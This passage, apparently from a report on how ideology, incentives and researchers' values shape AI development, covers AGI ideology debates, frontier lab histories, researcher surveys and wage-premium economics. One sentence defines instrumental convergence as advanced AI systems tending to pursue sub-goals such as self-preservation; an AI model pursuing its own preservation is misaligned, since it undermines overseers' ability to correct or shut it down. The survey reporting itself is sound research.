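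Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racist and ableist attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and benefit to evade accountability, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they also argue that engineers can test a product with a specific use, such as a braking system, but nobody can properly test a system for safety when its uses are undefined.

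The historical links matter most for the question of what gets built, and Torres gives several in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*. Yudkowsky took part in the extropian movement and later hired the AI theorist Ben Goertzel. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also founded a conference on superintelligence with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Torres credits that conference with helping DeepMind get its first money from Thiel.

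Critics of the TESCREAL label mostly accept that the groups overlap. A commenter on *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that overlapping circles of friends don't make a coherent ideology, and that the average effective altruist probably doesn't know what cosmism is. *Against TESCREALISM* disputes the claim of eugenic ancestry. It traces effective altruism to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, argues that none of them is a eugenicist, and adds that a movement doesn't inherit every view of the people who influenced the thinkers it draws on.

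Brennan's reply is more sympathetic. Brennan thinks the label helps outsiders see assumptions shared by people who disagree, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Democrats and Republicans both believe in elections and free speech. Andreessen and Yudkowsky, for example, both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest, since many people worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

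Torres answers that the differences are small. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, wants to speed it up, but Torres says that both ultimately want superintelligence to spread through space. Even if that is right, the shared ideology might help explain why AGI became a goal but can't explain how fast companies pursue it, since people who hold it are campaigning for opposite policies. Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a reader of the same article guessed that fewer than 20 per cent of technology company employees are, and neither offered a survey as evidence.

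*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a related disagreement between researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, and those who study loss of control over AI, though it stresses that real opinions don't divide neatly into two camps. The first group tends to think that developers have a lot of control over what AI does to society, and so bear responsibility for it. The second is more likely to think that geopolitics and competition partly determine the outcome. Researchers therefore disagree about whether their own values can steer AI, partly because of their other beliefs.

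### An ideology can be correct

A belief can be true even if it has an odd history or benefits the people who hold it. In 2021 Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should fear what AI already was and stop worrying about superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that harm now is no evidence against greater harm later, just as hurricanes today are no reason to dismiss forecasts of famine from climate change. Alexander also thought the evidence of present harm was weak, because a study Acemoglu co-wrote had found no detectable effect of AI on overall employment or wages in the occupations most exposed to it.

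If Alexander is right, Acemoglu had no grounds for dismissing one of the main beliefs in the field. But that wouldn't settle whether the belief directs research, since a researcher can be right about superintelligence and still neglect useful tools because of that belief.

Acemoglu's assessment of the technology has changed since then. The 2021 article said that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. In an August 2026 interview, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that "you have to really have your head in the sand" to consider AI a stochastic parrot, meaning a program that only produces plausible-sounding text. He praised its advances in coding, science and mathematical proofs, but he said that it still needs "detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and he still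 wanted to redirect it.

In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues called the pursuit of general, autonomous systems unproductive. Companies pursuing them have since built models that are very good at coding and mathematics, which weakens this part of the case against AGI. The success of the approach gives researchers a reason to work on general systems apart from ideology or money, but it doesn't show that the same effort would have achieved less elsewhere.

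### Four tests

People often describe the more flattering of their motives, so what they did, and when, is better evidence. Four questions help to separate ideology from economic incentive:

1. Did the belief come before the money? If somebody held it when it paid nothing, the money probably didn't create it.
2. Did its holders pay a cost for it? Turning down a higher salary counts. Taking a low salary in return for shares may just be an investment.
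3. Do people under the same incentives choose differently? If they do, something other than those incentives is affecting the choice.
4. Did the choice outlast a change in incentives? A company that keeps to a plan after it stops paying is probably committed to it for other reasons.

### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their belief in AGI clearly came first. Legg had been using the term for years, few researchers took the goal seriously, and nobody was selling anything like it. The founders also chose differently from most people with similar skills and opportunities, who were working on narrower academic problems or on products such as search and advertising.

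The evidence that DeepMind's founders made sacrifices for their goal is weaker. They took a risk, but they owned shares in the company, which Google bought in 2014. DeepMind kept its goal after the sale. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes its official long-term aim as "to solve intelligence". However, Google could afford years of research without a product, so the sale was not a hard test of the founders' commitment.

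Fear of AI was a large part of the stated motive for founding OpenAI in 2015. Elon Musk, one of the founders, testified in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". According to Fortune (2026), Musk traced the company's origin to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. But Musk was then suing OpenAI for more than $130 billion, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Musk vs. Altman*, in claims that the court dismissed. He also owned a competitor. His testimony is therefore weaker evidence of what the founders thought than anything they wrote in 2015.

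Emails suggest that the founders had a mission but thought carefully about money. In November 2015 Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better than the proposed structure, according to messages that OpenAI later released in its own defence. The founders chose a nonprofit, though OpenAI later changed its structure. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A donation to a nonprofit is better evidence of belief than an investment, although Musk could easily afford it.

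In December 2015 Sam Altman, another founder, warned Musk by email that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer. Altman thought they were all there for the mission, but he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk agreed. This suggests that the founders didn't want to rely only on employees' belief in the mission. Some employees might have stayed without the raise, but we can't tell from the emails how many.

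Founders who worried about Google's control of AGI set up a second organisation to build it, which may not be what a fearful person would have wanted. Their beliefs probably affected who led the field and how fast it moved, but they didn't turn it towards a different goal.

### The bet on larger models

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. OpenAI bet on scale when language models earned very little, and it didn't release ChatGPT until the end of 2022. But it already had a large investor, since Microsoft had announced its $1 billion investment before OpenAI finished GPT-3.

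Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and Google had more money and computing power than OpenAI. Yet OpenAI was the first to train a language model as large as GPT-3. One explanation is that OpenAI's leaders were more confident that larger models would work better. Another is that Google earned its money from search, which a good chatbot might have damaged, while OpenAI had no such business to protect. Because the two companies had different incentives, the third test can't distinguish between these explanations.

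Technical results also help explain what gets built. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that language models improved predictably as developers added parameters, data and computing power. After that, an engineer with no opinion about AGI had a good technical reason to train a larger model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them. Ideology is therefore most plausible as an explanation of the first steps, before the results were clear, and is much less needed to explain why the rest of the industry followed.

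### Meta and Anthropic

The leaders of Meta and Anthropic have disagreed publicly about risk and who should control AI. Amodei was an early member of the effective altruism movement, according to Torres, and has long warned of catastrophe. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to its models through an API. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for years that companies should publish their models' weights to spread power over AI widely. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed warnings of extinction.

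These choices fit both the leaders' beliefs and their companies' business interests. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. Publishing the weights cost Meta little revenue and put pressure on competitors that did sell access. Anthropic would have given away its main product by doing the same. In 2025, as Meta spent far more on AI, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He gave safety as the reason, but the higher cost of the models would also have given him a reason to be more selective.

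Incentives differed less within Meta. LeCun argued that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Zuckerberg put most of the money into language models anyway. LeCun continued his research in a smaller group, and left at the end of 2025 to pursue it in a new company. He was one of the most famous researchers in the field, but his strong belief determined only what he worked on, not what Meta built. Zuckerberg's beliefs had more influence on what the company built because he controlled the budget.

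### Beliefs that pay

Even if all these people are sincere, funding could still determine which of their beliefs become influential. Imagine 100 founders, of whom 10 want to build AGI and 90 have more modest plans. If investors fund eight of the 10 and four of the 90, people who believe in AGI will run two-thirds of the funded companies, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The successful founders then give interviews, hire people who agree with them and train the next generation of founders, which spreads the belief further.

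The first three tests can't rule this out. The eight funded believers held their view before they had any money, may have given up good salaries for it, and chose differently from 90 others with the same opportunities. But if investors had preferred something else, an equally sincere group with different beliefs would be running the industry. The tests can show that a person's belief is genuine, but not why that belief came to dominate.

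Investors may favour belief in AGI because a product that could do most human work has an enormous potential market. Even fear can help sales, since a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Bristow and colleagues list the extinction narrative's value to companies among the complications in this debate. Companies have also adapted the idea of AGI to commercial purposes. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. A contract needs a threshold that lawyers can check, so this isn't proof of cynicism, but a company could reach that profit without building the machine its founders described.

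Investors can only choose among the people who come to them. If nobody had wanted to build AGI in 2010, Thiel could not have funded DeepMind, and Musk and Altman might have had no Google project to fear. Someone would probably have found the commercial value of large models eventually, perhaps starting from translation or search. The early believers in AGI may have brought that discovery forward by several years and led the industry to aim for general systems.

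The fourth test, what happens when a belief is no longer rewarded, is the most useful against this selection effect. There has been little chance to apply it to AGI, because funding has mostly grown since 2010. Neural networks are an older example. Most of the field neglected them for decades, but LeCun and a small number of others kept working on them with little funding or prestige. Their belief was about a method rather than about what AI is for, but it sustained work on the method until better chips and more data made it valuable. Companies then adopted it very quickly, including many whose leaders had never shared the belief.

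## What do AI researchers value, and does it show in their work?

Founders and investors are a small part of the AI field. Most researchers have never controlled a large budget, and in surveys many of them ask for more research on safety, less military work and a smaller role for technology companies. However, the field's most cited papers rarely discuss social needs or possible harms.

### What researchers want

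In autumn 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the people they contacted, 17 per cent responded, or 524 in total. Among respondents, 68 per cent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Respondents mostly trusted scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries.

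*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, from October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. According to The Decoder, 70 per cent wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have a higher priority. The figure was 49 per cent in 2016, when the research project AI Impacts ran the first survey in the series. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024.

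The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers in an online archive, and 7.6 per cent of them started the survey. About 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81 per cent were men.

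These researchers are generally positive about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw roughly equal amounts and 9 per cent saw more risks. But a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Asked how governments should change their AI funding, respondents clearly favoured health care and education over military AI. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

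Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the real-world effects. Researchers can accept that responsibility without wanting to share decisions about research with the public. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, found that they wanted to involve the public "downstream, not upstream". They would rather hear from the public about how people use AI than about what to build. Kasy's proposal for public control over an AI system's objective would require upstream involvement.

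Of the UCL respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI development to go as quickly as possible. This fits the worry that belief in determinism discourages restraint, but people who already want AGI may also be more inclined to believe it is inevitable.

Many researchers who expect AGI don't regard it as the field's main goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, and 77 per cent of respondents put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. If these respondents are representative, the ideology that Acemoglu and his co-authors criticise is stronger at frontier companies than in the field as a whole. But respondents had to choose between two aims that a frontier company would say it combines.

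### How worried are they?

Estimates of how many researchers fear a catastrophe vary widely. In the UCL team's survey, only 3.4 per cent of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see this result as a corrective to the attention policymakers and the media give to extinction.

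This reading goes too far. Each person named only their greatest worry, and the answers varied widely, so every topic got a low score. The same reading would imply that hardly any AI researchers care about bias (4.5 per cent) or privacy (4.0 per cent).

Other surveys were more directly about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 international specialists in different AI risks, who aren't a sample of AI researchers in general.

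| Question | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing worries you most? | O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |
| Which three kinds of risk concern you most for 2025 to 2030? | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities |
| Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 78 per cent agreed |
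| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similarly bad? | Grace and colleagues | 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording, put it at 10 per cent or more |

These answers can be consistent, since one person might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, think researchers should take the risk seriously, and still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. O’Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how seriously researchers take the danger than of how large it is.

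Many AI researchers see both high risks and high benefits in the technology. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41 per cent as ambivalent in this sense, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Some researchers may have heard little of the case for worrying. In the survey of 111 experts, only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning about them might make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned might read more about them.

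### Company staff, and people who didn't answer

Academics and company researchers gave similar answers to many of the UCL questions. For example, 47 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of company researchers thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work. But company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent), and almost none named the environment.

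The gap between university and company experts is wider on trust in companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the US in 2024. Among those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, but the gap doesn't show this, because people who already distrust companies may avoid working for them.

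These surveys reveal little about frontier companies, whose staff are a small part of the field. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. If this difference holds more widely, the people closest to the technology are more worried about this risk than other researchers, though they may have more reason to believe in their own company's progress.

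In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing was voluntary, so we can't tell from the signatures what share of their colleagues agree. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a weaker demand than slowing down now.

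Support for slowing AI development may also have grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The UCL survey asked a different question, whether AI development should go as quickly as possible. The two results therefore don't establish a trend, since a researcher can reject maximum speed without wanting a slowdown.

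Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the response rate at 15 per cent and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation. Suppose that 70 per cent of respondents want more safety research but only 40 per cent of non-respondents do. Then only about 45 per cent of everyone invited would want it.

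Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but two professors of the same age in the same country can have very different opinions about AI. The bias could also run the other way. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she also pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

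The UCL survey was available only in English, and just 8 per cent of the respondents who gave a country worked in China, which has a much larger share of the world's AI researchers. Support for safety research looks fairly solid because it appears in several surveys with different samples, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### What their papers reveal

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) looked for researchers' values in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read each paper sentence by sentence and noted what its authors presented as good about their work, how they justified the project and whether they considered any negative effects.

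"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. The most common was performance, which appeared in 96 per cent of the papers. Generalisation, building on past work, quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty were also very common. Only 15 per cent linked the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share with at least one author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19.

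Birhane and colleagues argue that even the technical values have social consequences. Performance, for example, usually means average accuracy on a benchmark. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of users and 59 per cent of the time for the rest has an average accuracy of 95 per cent. It would score higher than a system that is right 94 per cent of the time for everyone, although many people would consider the second better.

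The study is better evidence of what the field rewards than of what researchers care about, because its sample contains only highly cited papers. Someone who proves a theorem about training algorithms may care deeply about poverty and have no reason to mention it in the paper. The sample also ends before 2020, when NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work.

Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) explains how benchmarks can favour some values without anyone intending it. Deep learning took over computer vision after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which supplied over a million labelled photographs. Neural networks do especially well when data and computing power are plentiful, so a competition that provides a lot of data is more likely to favour them.

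Suppose one method for reading medical scans is 85 per cent accurate after training on 200 scans and 88 per cent accurate after a million. Another goes from 70 per cent to 95 per cent. The second scores higher on any benchmark with a million training scans, so researchers start improving it, although the first would be better for a small hospital with 200 scans. Dotan and Milli argue that the field's preference for methods that need a lot of data and computing encourages organisations to collect personal data and concentrates power among those that can afford the computers. A researcher who picks the most accurate method contributes to both, whatever they think about privacy.

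It is also hard to infer the values behind a technical choice. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) examine the choice in medical imaging between adapting a foundation model (a large model already trained for many uses) and training a new model from scratch. For each option, they ask what reason someone might have for choosing it, then what reason lies behind that one, and so on.

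Baxter and Germani argue that people with opposing values can make the same choice. A researcher who wants a small, fast model will train a new one, and so will a researcher who wants to publish a novel design, even though novel designs tend to be larger. The same value can also support different choices. Adapting a foundation model instead of training a new one saves energy during training, but running such a large model uses more, so an environmentalist could choose either. Because Baxter and Germani rely on their own reasoning rather than on interviews, they show which motives are possible but not how common each one is.

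### How values get lost on the way to a paper

What researchers say they want differs greatly from what they publish. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classed only about 2 per cent of AI research from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. One reason is that it takes no effort to say in a survey that safety should have a higher priority, and respondents may hope that somebody else will do the work. But even researchers who want to do it themselves face several obstacles.

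A doctoral student might want to build a small model that can explain its diagnoses to doctors, but the supervisor's grant may pay for something else. If the student builds the model anyway, reviewers will compare it with larger models on a standard benchmark, where it may score two points lower. The student also needs several publications to get a job. Baxter and Germani note that a well-known foundation model speeds up research and is easy to describe, because a citation can replace pages of technical detail. After a year, the student may well be adapting a foundation model too, even though the supervisor, the reviewers and the student could all sincerely think that doctors need better explanations.

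Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues value. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who work on language technology what they thought and what they guessed others in the field thought. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47 per cent would. The majority may have been wrong about scale, since larger models have achieved a lot since then. But a student who overestimated support for this view might write a paper to please reviewers who were much rarer than the student thought.

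At companies, managers can intervene directly in what researchers publish. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Readers of the published papers could not have told which opinions were missing. This is one reason company papers are poor evidence of what company researchers believe.

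People who can't act on their values because of these obstacles may leave the field or never enter it. Surveys of published authors, including all the large ones above, then exclude them.

### Does it matter who does the research?

Obstacles like these probably do not completely remove the influence of researchers' personal priorities. Evidence from other fields suggests that replacing one group of researchers with another makes some difference to the work produced.

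Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021) used software to identify the subjects of about 440,000 American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35 per cent more likely to focus on women's health than patents by all-male teams. For example, if 10 of every 100 patents by all-male teams focused on women's health, 13 or 14 of every 100 by all-female teams would. The difference persisted over decades and across research areas. The researchers estimated that there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women if women and men had patented equally.

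The study compares existing teams, so it can't fully separate the effect of the inventors from that of their employers. For example, a company that works on women's health might hire more women. Many patents also never lead to a product.

Elias Einiö, Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel, in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, found a similar pattern for consumer goods. They linked data on innovators in the US and Finland to data on their customers. Innovators tended to create products for people who resembled them in gender, age and social background. The theory of directed technical change can't easily explain this, because an inventor who only wanted profit would look for the best market regardless of who was in it.

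However, neither study shows that values caused the difference. A woman may notice an unmet medical need because she has experienced it, and a founder from a poor family may know what poor families buy. Both could be trying to make as much money as possible. The studies do show that changing who gets to do research can change its direction, even if nobody's values change.

There are signs of the same thing in AI. In the UCL survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, began to study bias at MIT after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for classifying faces as male or female. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

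All three companies released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and these still misclassified 31 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The companies differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that the first study caused much of the improvement. The three companies also had a commercial reason to act, since a more accurate system is easier to sell.

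## How much does it cost a company when researchers object?

A company can usually get people to do work they dislike by paying them more. Economists call the extra pay a wage premium. The larger the premium, the more influence researchers' objections have, because a company can pay a small premium and carry on, but a large one makes some projects not worth doing.

The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who attributed the high pay of opera singers and dancers to the disgrace of performing for money, in a passage quoted in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024). He predicted that their pay would fall if the public stopped seeing this as disgraceful, because more people would apply.

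### A pool of 1,000 researchers

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a project that most of them would rather avoid. Each would join for some premium between 0 and 100 per cent of normal pay, and these premiums are spread evenly, so 10 people would accept 1 per cent, 20 would accept 2 per cent, and so on. A company that needs 200 people has to offer 20 per cent. If it can't tell who would have accepted less, it has to pay all 200 that premium.

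| People needed | Premium | Total extra pay, in normal salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 per cent | 10 |
| 200 | 20 per cent | 40 |
| 400 | 40 per cent | 160 |
| 800 | 80 per cent | 640 |

A project that hires four times as many staff has to spend 16 times as much on extra pay. Researchers' objections therefore add little to the costs of a project that needs a small part of the talent pool, but a lot to the costs of one that needs most of it.

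AI companies are in both situations. Many people can write machine-learning code, and a company needs only a small fraction of them. Far fewer have led the training of a frontier model, and several companies compete for them. If four rivals each need 200 of the 1,000, they need 800 in total, so each has to pay the 80 per cent premium.

A campaign against the project might do less than its organisers hope. Suppose it persuades the 300 people who already minded most to refuse at any price. The company that needs 200 people would still pay 20 per cent, because it was never going to hire those 300. The company that needs 800 would be 100 people short, whatever it paid. The campaign would raise costs for the smaller project only if it persuaded people who hadn't much minded the work before.

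The premium also affects who joins the company. The 200 people it hires would have accepted a premium of 10 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent for the whole pool. Economists call this sorting, and it weakens voice because the people most likely to object to a later decision never joined.

### Do people charge more for work they think is wrong?

Schneider and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

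$$w - c - \theta m \ge u$$

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people consider it, θ is how much this worker cares about that, and u is the value of the best alternative. The premium has to cover θm for the last person the company hires. If enough workers have a θ close to zero, the company can hire only them and pay almost nothing extra.

To look for premiums in actual wages, they asked students and a broadly representative sample of Swiss residents to rate how moral different industries were. They then compared the ratings with pay in a national labour survey, allowing for differences such as workers' experience and managerial duties. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4 and 14.8 per cent more, depending on the set of industries and who rated them. Weapons, wholesale tobacco and lending were among the industries rated poorly.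 These jobs may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record, so the higher pay isn't necessarily compensation for moral discomfort.

Schneider and colleagues therefore also created two artificial labour markets. In the first, 240 participants competed over 15 rounds to be hired as advisers. Some could only be hired to give honest advice, and others only to recommend an option that would cost the client money and reduce a donation to UNICEF by enough to treat one child for malaria. The honest job paid around 2.9 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest one paid about 2.6 francs more. The gap didn't shrink as participants gained experience, even though those who stayed out could see others repeatedly earning high wages.

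The sorting of participants by honesty was just as clear. Before the market opened, they played a game in which they could gain by lying at a charity's expense. Those who had lied for gain asked for work 91 per cent of the time in the market for dishonest advice, compared with 62 per cent for everyone else. In the market for honest advice, almost everybody asked for work.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, comes closer to the dilemma of a worried researcher considering a job at a frontier company. The disfavoured job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. This time, refusing the job achieved nothing, because the computer filled any vacancy. But someone who took the job could give up a little pay to move a smaller donation, so anyone who cared only about the outcome had a reason to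 take it.

Even so, the more honest participants asked for the work only 79 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those who had lied. Wages settled well above those for comparable work that did good. People seem to dislike taking part in harm even when their absence doesn't reduce it. This dislike makes the wage premium larger than it would be if everyone thought only about consequences, but it also leaves the job to people who care less. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, the more honest workers chose the costly moral option 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the others.

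Despite the sorting, people in the harmful job chose the moral option about 34 per cent of the time, twice as often as people in the beneficial job. The researchers hadn't predicted this. They suggest that higher pay made the moral option easier to afford, and that some people may have wanted to make up for taking the job.

Real companies worry about their reputation among recruits. Schneider and colleagues note that two tobacco companies have told their shareholders they had difficulty recruiting, and that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. But most AI work is less objectionable than selling cigarettes. In surveys, AI researchers object strongly to autonomous weapons and much less to military logistics, so θm is probably large for a few projects and close to zero for the rest.

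### Can a good cause lower the wage bill?

A company with an attractive mission might pay less than the going rate. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this by telling some people looking for short online jobs about the employer's social responsibility. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. On the freelancing site Elance, those who received the information asked for 44 per cent less for the same job than those who didn't. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks take minutes and pay cents, the average effect was small, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they otherwise demanded.

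Burbano's survey evidence suggests that workers on Mechanical Turk took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. That would appeal to a selfish person too, so the workers weren't necessarily being generous.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry firm. They advertised in 12 American cities and randomly varied the wage and the description of the firm for more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented raised applications by about 25 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for raising pay from $11 to $15 an hour. The message also attracted faster and more accurate workers, which cut the cost of each unit of output by roughly a quarter.

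A good cause can also have drawbacks for the employer. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 people and found that introducing a socially responsible programme led 20 per cent more of them to shirk their main task. List and Momeni think doing good in one respect made some workers feel entitled to behave badly in another.

These jobs were short and simple, so they give no reason to expect an AI researcher to accept 44 per cent less pay from a company with a mission. The direction of the effect still matters, because a frontier company that convinces recruits it is the responsible one can pay them less, or hire better people for the same money. Its rivals then have a reason to copy whatever convinced the recruits. The workers in these experiments were convinced by a message, which is easier to copy than conduct.

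### What scientists charge to give something up

Scientists often have to choose between higher pay and the freedom to publish. Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers, so that differences in ability would not distort the comparison. Jobs that gave more scope for science paid less. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) examines how widespread the willingness to accept lower pay is, using a survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

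This doesn't fit the even spread in the example. Suppose instead that 350 of the 1,000 researchers need no premium, 100 refuse at any price, and the other 550 are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. A company that needs 200 people then pays nothing extra. One that needs 800 pays a premium of 82 per cent, slightly more than before, and one that needs 950 can't staff the project at all. If attitudes to other disfavoured work are similarly divided, small projects will cost little more even when many researchers object.

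Companies that hire the cheapest recruits may not get the best ones. Candidates who considered themselves highly able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, concluded that a firm could keep its results secret without paying large premiums by hiring people who cared little about publishing, but that its workforce might be less able. Frontier companies have become more secretive and still recruit leading researchers. High salaries or access to scarce computing power may have made up for the lost chance to publish.

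Simple comparisons can exaggerate how much pay scientists give up for their freedom. According to *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the gap between academic and industrial pay shrinks from 28 to 13 per cent after allowing for differences between the people who choose each career.

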